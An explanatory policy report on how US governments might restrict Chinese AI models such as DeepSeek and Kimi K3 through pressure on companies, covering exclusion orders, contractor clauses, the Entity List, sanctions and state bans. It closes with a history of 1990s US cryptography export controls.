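# Can governments restrict access to foreign AI models by putting pressure on companies?

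## How can pressure on companies restrict a foreign AI model?

A government that wants a foreign artificial intelligence (AI) model out of its economy can ban it or make companies wary of using, hosting or selling it. Enterprise pressure is government action that reduces the use of a product by raising the legal, commercial or reputational risk to companies that use or supply it. Most of the recent debate concerns its use by the United States against Chinese models, which many American companies have adopted because they are cheap and, on many tasks, nearly as good as American ones.

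In July 2026, just after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Dean Ball predicted how Washington would respond. Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, judged the model about level with the best public models of early 2026. He argued that the administration did not need a ban because it could direct every agency to issue "soft law", or non-binding guidance and warnings. For example, the Federal Reserve could publish a bulletin reporting that Chinese models may contain backdoors, even without a strong case. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," Ball wrote in the post, which the blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reprints in full.

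Even a vague government warning can be enough to steer a regulated company away from a foreign AI model. A bank that runs a Chinese model saves a little money on each query, but if an examiner later objects, the bank has to defend the choice, document its checks and perhaps rebuild the system. It can avoid that risk by paying more for an American model. The same warning has much less effect on a ten-person startup with no examiner and a tight budget.

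Ball also thought the government could overdo it. Too much risk would deter the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) from serving Chinese models, and startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Ball expected regulated firms to stop using Chinese models while the big clouds kept serving them to everyone else, so much of the use would continue. This forecast is narrower than the quarrel over it suggested.

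The quarrel was mostly about whether Ball was giving advice. *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Business Insider report that Ball soon explained the post was a forecast and not a policy recommendation. A Ukrainian account, Сизов's *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (2026), treats the follow-up as a retreat. The original wording supports either reading. Ball "would guess" that the administration will "realize" what its "best strategy" is, which is a prediction but also implies that Ball thinks the strategy is best. However, in the same exchange Ball complained that federal departments had blocked Chinese AI on "ill-justified claims of danger", which suggests Ball was not advocating the method. Ball's employer, OpenAI, does have a stake because it sells access to closed models, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's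 Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* pointed out that cheap Chinese alternatives put pressure on its prices. Neither Ball's intent nor OpenAI's stake affects whether the forecast is correct.

Officials had already considered several of the tools Ball had in mind. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that in 2025 the administration weighed a security advisory, new supply-chain rules, and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches. It also considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting controlled goods and technology to listed foreign parties without a licence. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all four. By July 2026, one source described an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban, consisting of procurement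 rules, Entity List threats and public campaigns against American companies that use Chinese models.

### Services, weights and derivatives

The companies a government can usefully pressure depend on where the model runs. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. A computer uses these numbers to calculate an answer to each question. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model themselves, while everyone else has to rely on someone to run it for them.

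A hosted service is a model that runs on someone else's servers. People reach it through an app, and software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive the results. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are offered this way. The customer never holds the model's weights. The operator can close an account, block a country or shut down the whole service. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) lists account creation, payment signals and query patterns as things the operator can see.

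An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and change it. People often call such models open source, although a strict definition would also require the training data and methods. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* observes that most users ignore the difference, since they can build on the weights alone. In practice, publication cannot be undone, because existing copies keep working even if the developer withdraws the file.

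A model can be available only from its developer at first and from other organisations later. Kimi K3 was available only from Moonshot at launch, and within three days demand so exceeded the company's computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained that other organisations could then host and modify the model themselves. Once they can, a government that wants to stop K3 has to deal with many more parties than Moonshot.

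Developers then build on what others publish. They make derivative models by training an existing model further or compressing it, and often release the result under a new name. A company might train a general Chinese model on its own customer-service records, producing a model that behaves differently but keeps nearly all of the original's structure. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. The new model need not contain any of the original's weights, so comparing the two files may not reveal that they are related.

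In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, Fable, on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. In an August letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) describes it as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and separates it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed ones. Microsoft sells access to many developers' models and would lose from a broad restriction, but the distinction is sound. The accusation against Moonshot concerns how it obtained Fable's outputs.

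### Four routes into a company

An American company can use Kimi K3 by opening an account with Moonshot. Its prompts, and any customer data in them, then go to servers that Moonshot runs. Moonshot is largely outside American jurisdiction, but the US government can put pressure on the companies that connect it to American users. These include app stores, payment companies, network operators, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which lets developers use hundreds of competing models through one account. The government can also put pressure on the customer. Because all the prompts go through one operator, a block at any of these points can cut off many users at once.

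The company can instead buy access to a copy hosted by somebody else. A cloud provider downloads the weights, runs them in its own data centre and charges by use. The prompts go to the provider and need never reach the developer, so experts tend to think a data leak to China is unlikely, though possible, when the model runs on American servers, Сизов reports. The obvious targets for pressure are the hyperscalers, the smaller hosting firms and the repositories they download from, above all Hugging Face, the most familiar platform for distributing models. The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 was aimed at this group. American hosts are easy to pressure because they have assets, lawyers and government contracts. Ball's warning about overdoing it applies here, because startups with no government business depend on these hosts.

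A company with enough money and skill can run the model on its own machines, though the largest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed to four bits each. The recent Nvidia processors that The Decoder names as suitable hold 288 gigabytes each, so the parameters alone take up five of them. Semafor put the cost of a cluster for K3's most capable version at several million dollars. Smaller models need far less. Once a company has downloaded a model, it can use it without any outside firm, so a government has to put pressure on the company itself. It can reach a bank through its supervisor, a defence contractor through its contracts, and perhaps others through their auditors and insurers. Officials have very little leverage over a private company that answers to no regulator and sells nothing to the state.

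Finally, a company may buy a coding assistant or customer-support system without knowing that the vendor built it on a derivative of a Chinese model, possibly under a new name. Governments can put pressure on the vendor through disclosure rules or through customers who ask where the model came from. The vendor must itself get the model by one of the other routes, so pressure on its cloud host can affect its customers too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-tool maker Anysphere in a joint investigation with the chamber's select committee on China, argues that derivatives are much harder to trace than foreign telecoms equipment and can take months to replace. The committee chairmen want legislation, and this argument helps their case. The difficulty of tracing derivatives also counts against the simple version of Ball's forecast, because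 a firm cannot back away from a model it does not know it has.

### Three tests

Whether enterprise pressure works is really three separate matters, and a campaign can succeed on one while failing on the others.

Ball predicted that companies under pressure would stop using Chinese models. Company announcements are weak evidence that they have stopped, since a bank can remove a model from its approved list and still receive it through a vendor. It is also hard to tell whether government pressure is the cause when a company does stop. Thezvi doubted that the government needed to act at all, because an established firm with public contracts would already dislike being known to use Chinese models. Ball thought official signals had begun to work, and listed the departments of war, transportation, energy, agriculture and commerce, along with NASA and Congress, as having blocked Chinese AI for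 their staff. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, replied that Congress had only passed a law restricting some uses of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and of its parent High-Flyer, with waivers available. If Michael is right, firms that drop every Chinese model are responding to more than the law.

Pressure on companies may not reduce total use of a foreign model, because other users may adopt it faster than regulated firms drop it. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare. The departmental blocks on Ball's list were in place over the same period, so whatever their effect on banks, they did not stop this growth. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices and are probably very unlike cautious large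 companies, and its traffic excludes models that firms run on their own machines. No public count covers all four routes, so a fall in total use would be hard to establish even if it had occurred.

Pressure on companies can move the remaining use of a model somewhere riskier. Suppose the large American cloud providers stop offering Kimi K3. A startup that had been sending customer records to a data centre in Virginia might open an account with Moonshot, or with an obscure host that has poor security and little accountability. The cloud providers would have complied, and measured use might even have fallen, but the startup's data would be easier for a foreign government to obtain. An advisory that leads a bank to switch to an American model does not have this side effect. The result depends on which firm officials press and what its customers can do next.

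### Keeping models in and keeping models out

Conversely, governments also press companies to keep domestic technology from reaching foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

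Episodes like this one, and the older American controls on exporting cryptography, help show how firms behave when they cannot tell whom a rule covers. Anthropic, for example, cut off Americans who were outside the directive. These cases are weaker evidence of how far pressure can restrict a foreign model. The Commerce Department was dealing with a single American company that controlled access to its own models. Once Kimi K3's weights are public, officials who want it out of American offices have no equivalent company to write to.

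In early December 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese AI models. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the Commerce Department had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. The binding restrictions, including an exclusion order against DeepSeek, applied mainly to the government's own purchasing and systems, while private companies faced warnings, threats and questions from Congress.

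## What legal tools can make companies drop a foreign model?

In the United States, the main binding order against a Chinese model is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which covers DeepSeek. It binds federal civilian agencies and applies to private companies only when they work for those agencies. The order has a release date of 24 July 2026 and was released under the name of Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, but the government did not publish it in its official journal, the Federal Register, until 20 October, as notice 2026-21447.

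The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed it after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred federal agencies from using software from the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2017, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. A supplier has little recourse after the decision, according to *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. The intelligence director issued the first order under the law, against the software company Acronis. It took effect in July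 2025 and has no end date.

### The DeepSeek order

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the DHS order at length. Agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and the ban covers approved product lists and online government marketplaces. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek products from their systems or request an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or those that handle the most sensitive intelligence, which other officials oversee. A law Congress passed in December 2025 already targeted DeepSeek on some of those systems.

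An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and propose other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, approves or refuses the request. Requests are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. If counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the Federal Register published the order, but the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, instead reports that Mullin's letter dates from 26 June and that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. Bot Mutiny's version is probably more reliable because it uses the notice's own wording.

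Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own hosted service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities have wide power to access private companies' systems. Account creation collects personal information, prompts may carry sensitive data to China, and researchers found serious vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app. None of this applies to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them in its own data centre. For that case, Mullin said only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The removal duty nevertheless covers both the hosted service and locally run weights. Private companies can therefore learn much more from the order about the risk of DeepSeek's app than about the risk of its weights.

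The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Whether it reaches derivative models depends on this phrase, which nobody has defined. It plainly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It probably covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that the American search company Perplexity trained further in 2025 to remove Chinese censorship. The smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs are a harder case. They combine an American model's structure with training data from a Chinese model. DeepSeek released them itself, but other developers use the same method. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers software that a programmer wrote with a DeepSeek coding assistant, since that software may contain no model at all. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) takes the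 broad view that the ban covers any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an agency would have to know which tools its suppliers' programmers used.

Even on a narrow reading, agencies will struggle to find every use of DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, identifies third-party implementations as the main difficulty in tracking compliance. An agency can search its network for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, but that search won't find a renamed model running inside a vendor's product on an American cloud.

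### What contractors have to do

A standard contract clause, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), numbered 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, applies the order to companies that sell to the government. A contractor may not supply a prohibited product, or use one "as part of the performance of the contract", unless it has a waiver. DHS orders apply to civilian contracts, while contracts from Defense Department offices follow that department's own orders, so order 2026-01 does not by default cover a company with only military customers.

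An order issued after the government has invited bids binds the contract only if the agency amends the invitation or modifies the contract, but the reporting duty applies either way. Contractors must search SAM.gov, the government's database for suppliers, at least once every three months. If they find a new order that could affect their supply chain, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied or used anything it covers. A contractor that finds something must report the contract, product, vendor and model number within three business days. Within ten more business days, it must describe what it did to prevent the use and what it will do in future. Prime contractors must also write the clause into their subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software, but subcontractors do not have to make the quarterly search.

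The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, and expressly does not require an internal or outside audit. A contractor can therefore make a reasonable inquiry and still miss a renamed DeepSeek derivative that its customer-support vendor runs without having told anyone. The clause gives companies a reason to remove any DeepSeek they know about, but less reason to look for more, because finding it starts the three-day clock.

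The clause sets no penalty of its own, so the ordinary penalties for contractors apply. The government can end the contract or bar the company from future ones. A company that depends on federal work would lose far more from being barred than from giving up a cheap model. Bidders must also declare that they do not propose to supply or use prohibited products, and a knowingly false declaration can lead to a suit for triple damages under the False Claims Act.

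Contractors also have to guess what "use" means until regulators define it, as a law firm complained in the National Law Review after the Acronis order. A consultant who drafts a federal report with DeepSeek has clearly used it on the contract. It is less clear whether a company has done so if the payroll software it uses to pay people working on the contract includes a DeepSeek feature. A cautious company would remove DeepSeek from all its systems, which goes further than the clause requires.

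Other contract terms could go further. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a clause that would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems". According to LexBlog, the draft prohibited "AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities" and made contractors responsible for the AI services they bought from others. Such a rule would cover Moonshot and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek, and nobody would need to show a link to a named company. The GSA incorporated some public comments and then issued a policy that officials can use in new contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

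### Does the order deter private firms?

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the DeepSeek order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that some experts nevertheless expect it to change private behaviour, and that it may affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose. Experts quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times predicted higher AI costs and damage to innovation, and doubted that restrictions would curb the global reach of Chinese models. Both forecasts could be right, since American firms could move away from Chinese models while the rest of the world keeps using them. But both are guesses made within days of the announcement, and Global Times has an obvious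 interest in portraying American restrictions as futile.

The law is most likely to deter a software vendor with some federal customers. The vendor would have to either keep a separate version of its product without DeepSeek and prove that the two never mix, or drop DeepSeek for everyone, which is usually cheaper. Contractors also have little reason to count on the courts, because the Court of Appeals in Washington read the 2018 Act broadly in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported. A startup with no federal customers faces none of these costs.

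However, a vendor that drops DeepSeek does not have to switch to an American model. Johnson notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, and Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen would do much the same work at a similar price. Unless a contract has a broader clause, a vendor can comply by switching to one of them. The only deterrent is the fear that a later order might cover those models too, and it is hard to say how many vendors have that fear.

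### The Entity List

If the US put DeepSeek on its Entity List, the licence requirement would not cover companies that download its models. The requirement applies when the listed party is the buyer, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user of what an American firm sends, but in a download DeepSeek is the supplier. Press accounts tend to treat the Entity List as the stronger tool. Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (June 2026), a blog's copy of an anonymously sourced news story, described a listing more broadly than the export regulations do, as something that would "formally restrict American companies from doing business with the firm".

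Published weights are also protected because the regulations exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, including by downloading it from a public website. A listing therefore does not forbid an American company to download a listed developer's published model, run it, change it or sell access to it from an American data centre. The Commerce Department also exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule controlling the weights of the most advanced models, and it abandoned the whole rule that May.

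A listing does cover what companies send back to the developer. Ordinary unpublished source code counts as controlled software, even if it has no military use. An engineer who pastes a company's private code into a listed developer's chatbot is, on a plain reading, exporting that code without a licence. The same problem arises if a cloud provider sends the developer private engineering work to help a model run faster. A careful legal department would therefore block the developer's hosted service, but could still allow a downloaded copy of the model. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Without proving intent, the government can impose civil fines of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

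Export controls are designed to govern what leaves the country. The Commerce Department could therefore use them in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but they are poorly suited to keeping foreign models out.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. The listing requires a licence to export to Zhipu anything that the export regulations control. In July 2025 Zhipu published the weights of its GLM-4.5 model under the permissive MIT licence. Later that year, despite the listing, the Californian chip company Cerebras was selling access to the next version, GLM-4.6, from its own machines. Developers continued to use GLM models widely, especially for writing code, and Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

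Zhipu's placement on the Entity List may have deterred some companies from adopting GLM, but nobody can count them because compliance departments do not publish their refusals. Still, an American company has sold GLM openly, which it could not have done if the listing cut off American access to the model, as press accounts suggest it did. The listing probably hurt Zhipu in other ways, such as by limiting its access to American chips and software, which makes it harder to build the next model.

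DeepSeek has stayed off the Entity List. According to the story that Awesome Capital copied, the government had treated DeepSeek and more than 100 other entities as security risks after months of review, but then held back from listing any of them. Axios reported that fear of harming American innovation had already stopped a plan to list Chinese laboratories in 2025. Relations with Beijing are probably a second reason. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reported that when DHS published the much milder DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of ignoring the consensus between the two heads of state and promised "all necessary measures" against any substantive harm.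 A listing would have invited a sharper reply and done little to reduce American use of DeepSeek's models.

### The Kaspersky ban and the dropped drafts

The Commerce Department has different powers over foreign technology entering the country. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the risk to the country is too great. China and Russia are both listed as adversaries. The powers cover anyone in the United States who buys, imports, installs or uses such technology. Of the tools discussed here, only these supply-chain rules could, as written, cover every way a company gets a Chinese model.

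The Commerce Department first used its powers over foreign information technology against a single company in June 2024. It prohibited Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to new American customers from 20 July, and from sending updates to existing ones from 29 September. The ban also covered resale and other companies' products containing Kaspersky's software, but exempted purely informational and training services. DHS had removed Kaspersky from federal systems seven years earlier, while the 2024 ban applied to every private customer in the country.

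Under the department's ban, individuals and companies could legally keep using the copies of Kaspersky's antivirus software they had, but anyone who sold, resold or updated it faced penalties similar to those for breaking export controls. Stopping the updates was enough, because antivirus software is nearly useless without constant updates on new threats. In September 2024, many American customers found that Kaspersky had replaced its program on their computers with another company's product, UltraAV.

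A ban on DeepSeek's hosted service would work in the same way, since every answer has to come from DeepSeek's servers. Published weights, however, need no updates, so a company that downloaded a model in 2025 can run the same file in 2028 and get answers as good as before. The model will fall behind newer ones, but more slowly than antivirus software goes out of date, and the company can train it further itself. Officials could still prohibit American clouds from hosting the model, or vendors from building it into their products, because those companies' sales are visible. Enforcing the ban against a company that runs the model privately would depend on the company's honesty or an inspection.

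The department has also been wary of restricting open software in its own rules. Its January 2025 rule on connected cars bars Chinese and Russian software from certain vehicle systems, starting with the 2027 model year. It exempts open-source software, unless someone has modified it for private purposes and not shared the result. A rule on Chinese models with the same exemption would let companies run DeepSeek as published but, oddly, might apply to them once they trained it on their own data. The exemption might also not cover most open-weight models, since they might not count as open source under a strict definition.

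The supply-chain rules and the liability order that the administration dropped in 2025 would each have put direct legal pressure on American companies that host Chinese models for private customers. A supply-chain rule could have barred Amazon, Microsoft and every smaller host from offering certain models. The liability order would have let them continue but made them pay when something went wrong. A large cloud company might well have dropped the models anyway, because the cost of a breach is hard to estimate and Chinese models are a small part of its business. Without either measure, American hosts could keep offering the models, which is how many American startups use them.

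### Blocking sanctions

The Treasury can impose broader restrictions on a company than the Commerce Department can, and its secretary has floated sanctions on Moonshot. If the Treasury puts a developer on its list of blocked persons, Americans may not deal in any property in which the developer has an interest. They may not pay the developer, accept its services or sign a contract with it, and banks must freeze its assets. The block automatically extends to any company at least half owned by blocked persons. The Treasury can fine even someone who did not know that the other party was blocked, and the maximum penalties are similar to those for Entity List violations.

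Sanctions on a developer would end lawful American use of its hosted service almost at once, because banks and payment companies would refuse the business. Their effect on weights is much less certain. A host that pays the developer or has a commercial agreement with it would have to stop. Some licences require large companies to make such an agreement. If the licence is free and a copy is already on an American server, the developer may have little remaining interest beyond copyright. The sanctions law also exempts the exchange of information, and the courts might apply that exemption to published weights. A derivative that an American company made and sells under its own name has an even weaker connection to the developer. But few legal departments would want to test these limits, because the company could lose its bank accounts if it were wrong.

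Sanctions are also the hardest tool to limit to AI. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one of the world's largest online retailers and has many American trading partners, so blocking it would mostly disrupt trade unrelated to its models. A small laboratory such as Moonshot or DeepSeek is an easier target.

### State bans on government devices

State governments moved before Washington did. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek by executive action in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, for example, bars state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's apps on equipment the state owns or leases. It gave them until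 12 February 2025 to delete any they already had, and it bans everyone from using the apps over the state's wireless networks.

Virginia enforces its order as an employer and a customer, so the likely penalty is discipline at work or the loss of a contract. Contractors may keep using DeepSeek on their own laptops and networks. The order is also limited to applications "developed by DeepSeek", so it does not clearly cover an American company's product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. This is much narrower than the federal phrase about "DeepSeek implementations", and much easier to obey, because a technician can block an app on a state phone in an afternoon.

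The table shows how each tool applies to the four ways a company can get a foreign model. The entries for supply-chain rules and sanctions describe what those tools could do, because the US government had not used either against a Chinese model developer by early December 2026.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Developer's own service | Copy on an American host | Company's own machines | Inside a vendor's product |
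|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies, and contractors on their contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but "implementations" is undefined |
| Entity List | Anyone sending controlled items to the listed party | Only the private code or technology a user sends | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain rules | Anyone in the United States | Yes | Yes | On paper, but hard to detect | Yes, if the vendor discloses the model |
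| Blocking sanctions | All Americans | Yes | Yes, if the host pays or contracts with the developer | Doubtful for free weights | Doubtful for derivatives |
| State device bans (Virginia's terms) | State staff and contractors on state equipment, and anyone on state wireless networks | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly |

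## What did the US controls on exporting cryptography achieve?

The US government never restricted the use of encryption at home, and for most of the 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength there. Yet many of them gave their American customers weak encryption, largely because export rules made weak products much easier to sell abroad than strong ones, and most companies wanted to make only one product.

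Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the decades after the Second World War most buyers were governments and armies, so the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. To sell it abroad, a company needed a licence for the particular product and customer. The State Department could refuse on broad national-interest grounds, without court review. It took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so had an interest in foreigners not encrypting them.

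*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996), the fullest account from the time, concluded that the controls had two purposes: to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, wrote the report at the request of Congress. The officials in charge of the controls did not expect to stop encryption permanently, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would intercept less in the long run.

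*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a domestic purpose for the controls too. Whitfield Diffie helped invent the public-key cryptography behind internet commerce, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports. They write that the government tried and failed to get legal control over cryptographic research after academics began publishing on it in the 1970s. It then found that export rules could hold back the use of encryption at home as well as abroad. Nobody seriously tried to get Congress to limit domestic use.

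### Forty bits

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Companies could export mass-market programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if the programs used one of two RSA algorithms with a key no longer than 40 bits. After a single government review of each product, the company could sell it abroad without a licence for every customer.

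A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so it has about 1.1 trillion possible values. An eavesdropper with enough computing power can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of values to try. The Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data, had a 56-bit key with about 72 quadrillion possible values, 65,536 times as many. Using a longer key takes almost no extra time or money. The council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

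Researchers and hobbyists soon showed in public how long such keys lasted.

| Date | Key length | Who broke it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | An undergraduate at MIT | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
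| June 1997 | 56 bits | The DESCHALL project | Thousands of volunteers' computers | About four and a half months |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | distributed.net | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

The MIT student's computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to test every 40-bit key and some 2,700 years to test every 56-bit key. Two and a half years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a 56-bit key in a little over two days. It could have searched the same share of the 40-bit keys in about three seconds.

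### One version for everyone

The council described how the 40-bit limit affected Americans, although it did not apply to them. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada that used 128-bit keys by default. It also offered a free version for download, which it limited to exportable strength because people abroad could download it too. The download was more convenient, and far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council expected many would not bother.

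Writing a second version of a program with a longer key was fairly cheap, and most of the extra cost came from marketing, supporting and maintaining two products for years. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so few could afford a product for the home market alone. Diffie and Landau add that the strong and weak versions had to work with each other, and that selling a stronger version at home showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Companies would have accepted all this if enough Americans had demanded better security, but most didn't. The council concluded that the controls drove large vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" that would pass export review. The FBI told the council that the controls had quite possibly reduced the number of encryption products on sale to Americans and delayed their release.

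Some companies gave up more than the rules required. Products that only verified a user's identity were exempt from the strict controls, but one company told the council that it had removed all the cryptography from a product, including the identity checks, because it expected trouble. For the same reason, most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, removed the code it needed to verify them. Another firm was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality.

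Companies were this cautious largely because they could not tell where the limits were. The State Department did not have to explain a refusal, and its reasons were sometimes classified. Unlike large firms, small firms had no lawyers who knew the system, and the council thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. It also noted that vague rules appeal to officials, because companies go right up to the limit of a clear rule but stay well back from a vague one. Ball's forecast about bulletins and warnings assumes that companies will respond to vagueness in the same way.

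### The key-recovery bargain

By 1993 the government wanted strong encryption that it could open. Its first attempt, Clipper, was an 80-bit system in which federal agencies held a copy of each key, split into two parts. The government adopted Clipper as a standard, but few people bought it.

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It let companies export 56-bit products in 1997 and 1998 if they committed to building key recovery. Key recovery gave someone other than the user, such as the customer's security department or an outside agent, a way to obtain the key, and the authorities could then get it from them. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, a manufacturer had to submit a plan for developing, making and marketing products with recovery features. After a single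 review, companies could export products of any key length that already had these features.

Several well-known companies accepted, including, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, Netscape, Digital Equipment and Trusted Information Systems, a security firm that itself sold recovery technology. Tech Monitor reported that IBM's subsidiary Lotus instead used 56-bit keys and gave the US government 16 of the bits, so the government had to search for only 40 bits while everyone else had to search for all 56.

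Companies gave up little in the deal, since they could export at once in return for a plan to develop key recovery products. The government was relying on customers to buy those products once they were available, but could not make them do so. A business might well want a spare key to files that an employee has encrypted, but it gains little from a spare key to a message in transit, because it can usually send the message again.

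Foreign buyers were especially suspicious. In September 1998, an advisory subcommittee of the President's Export Council reported that foreign governments and rival companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government (reprinted in Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). The subcommittee, which included people from industry, thought that these governments and companies had misread the policy, "perhaps deliberately", but it also blamed American rules that demanded an unrealistic level of access.

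Support inside the government weakened too. Officials had defended the policy in public by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, since they could hardly say that they wanted to read friendly countries' mail. According to Diffie and Landau, the proposals therefore moved towards what police needed, which was access to particular suspects' messages under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to scan traffic in bulk without anyone's cooperation, so this was little use to them, and they stopped pressing so hard.

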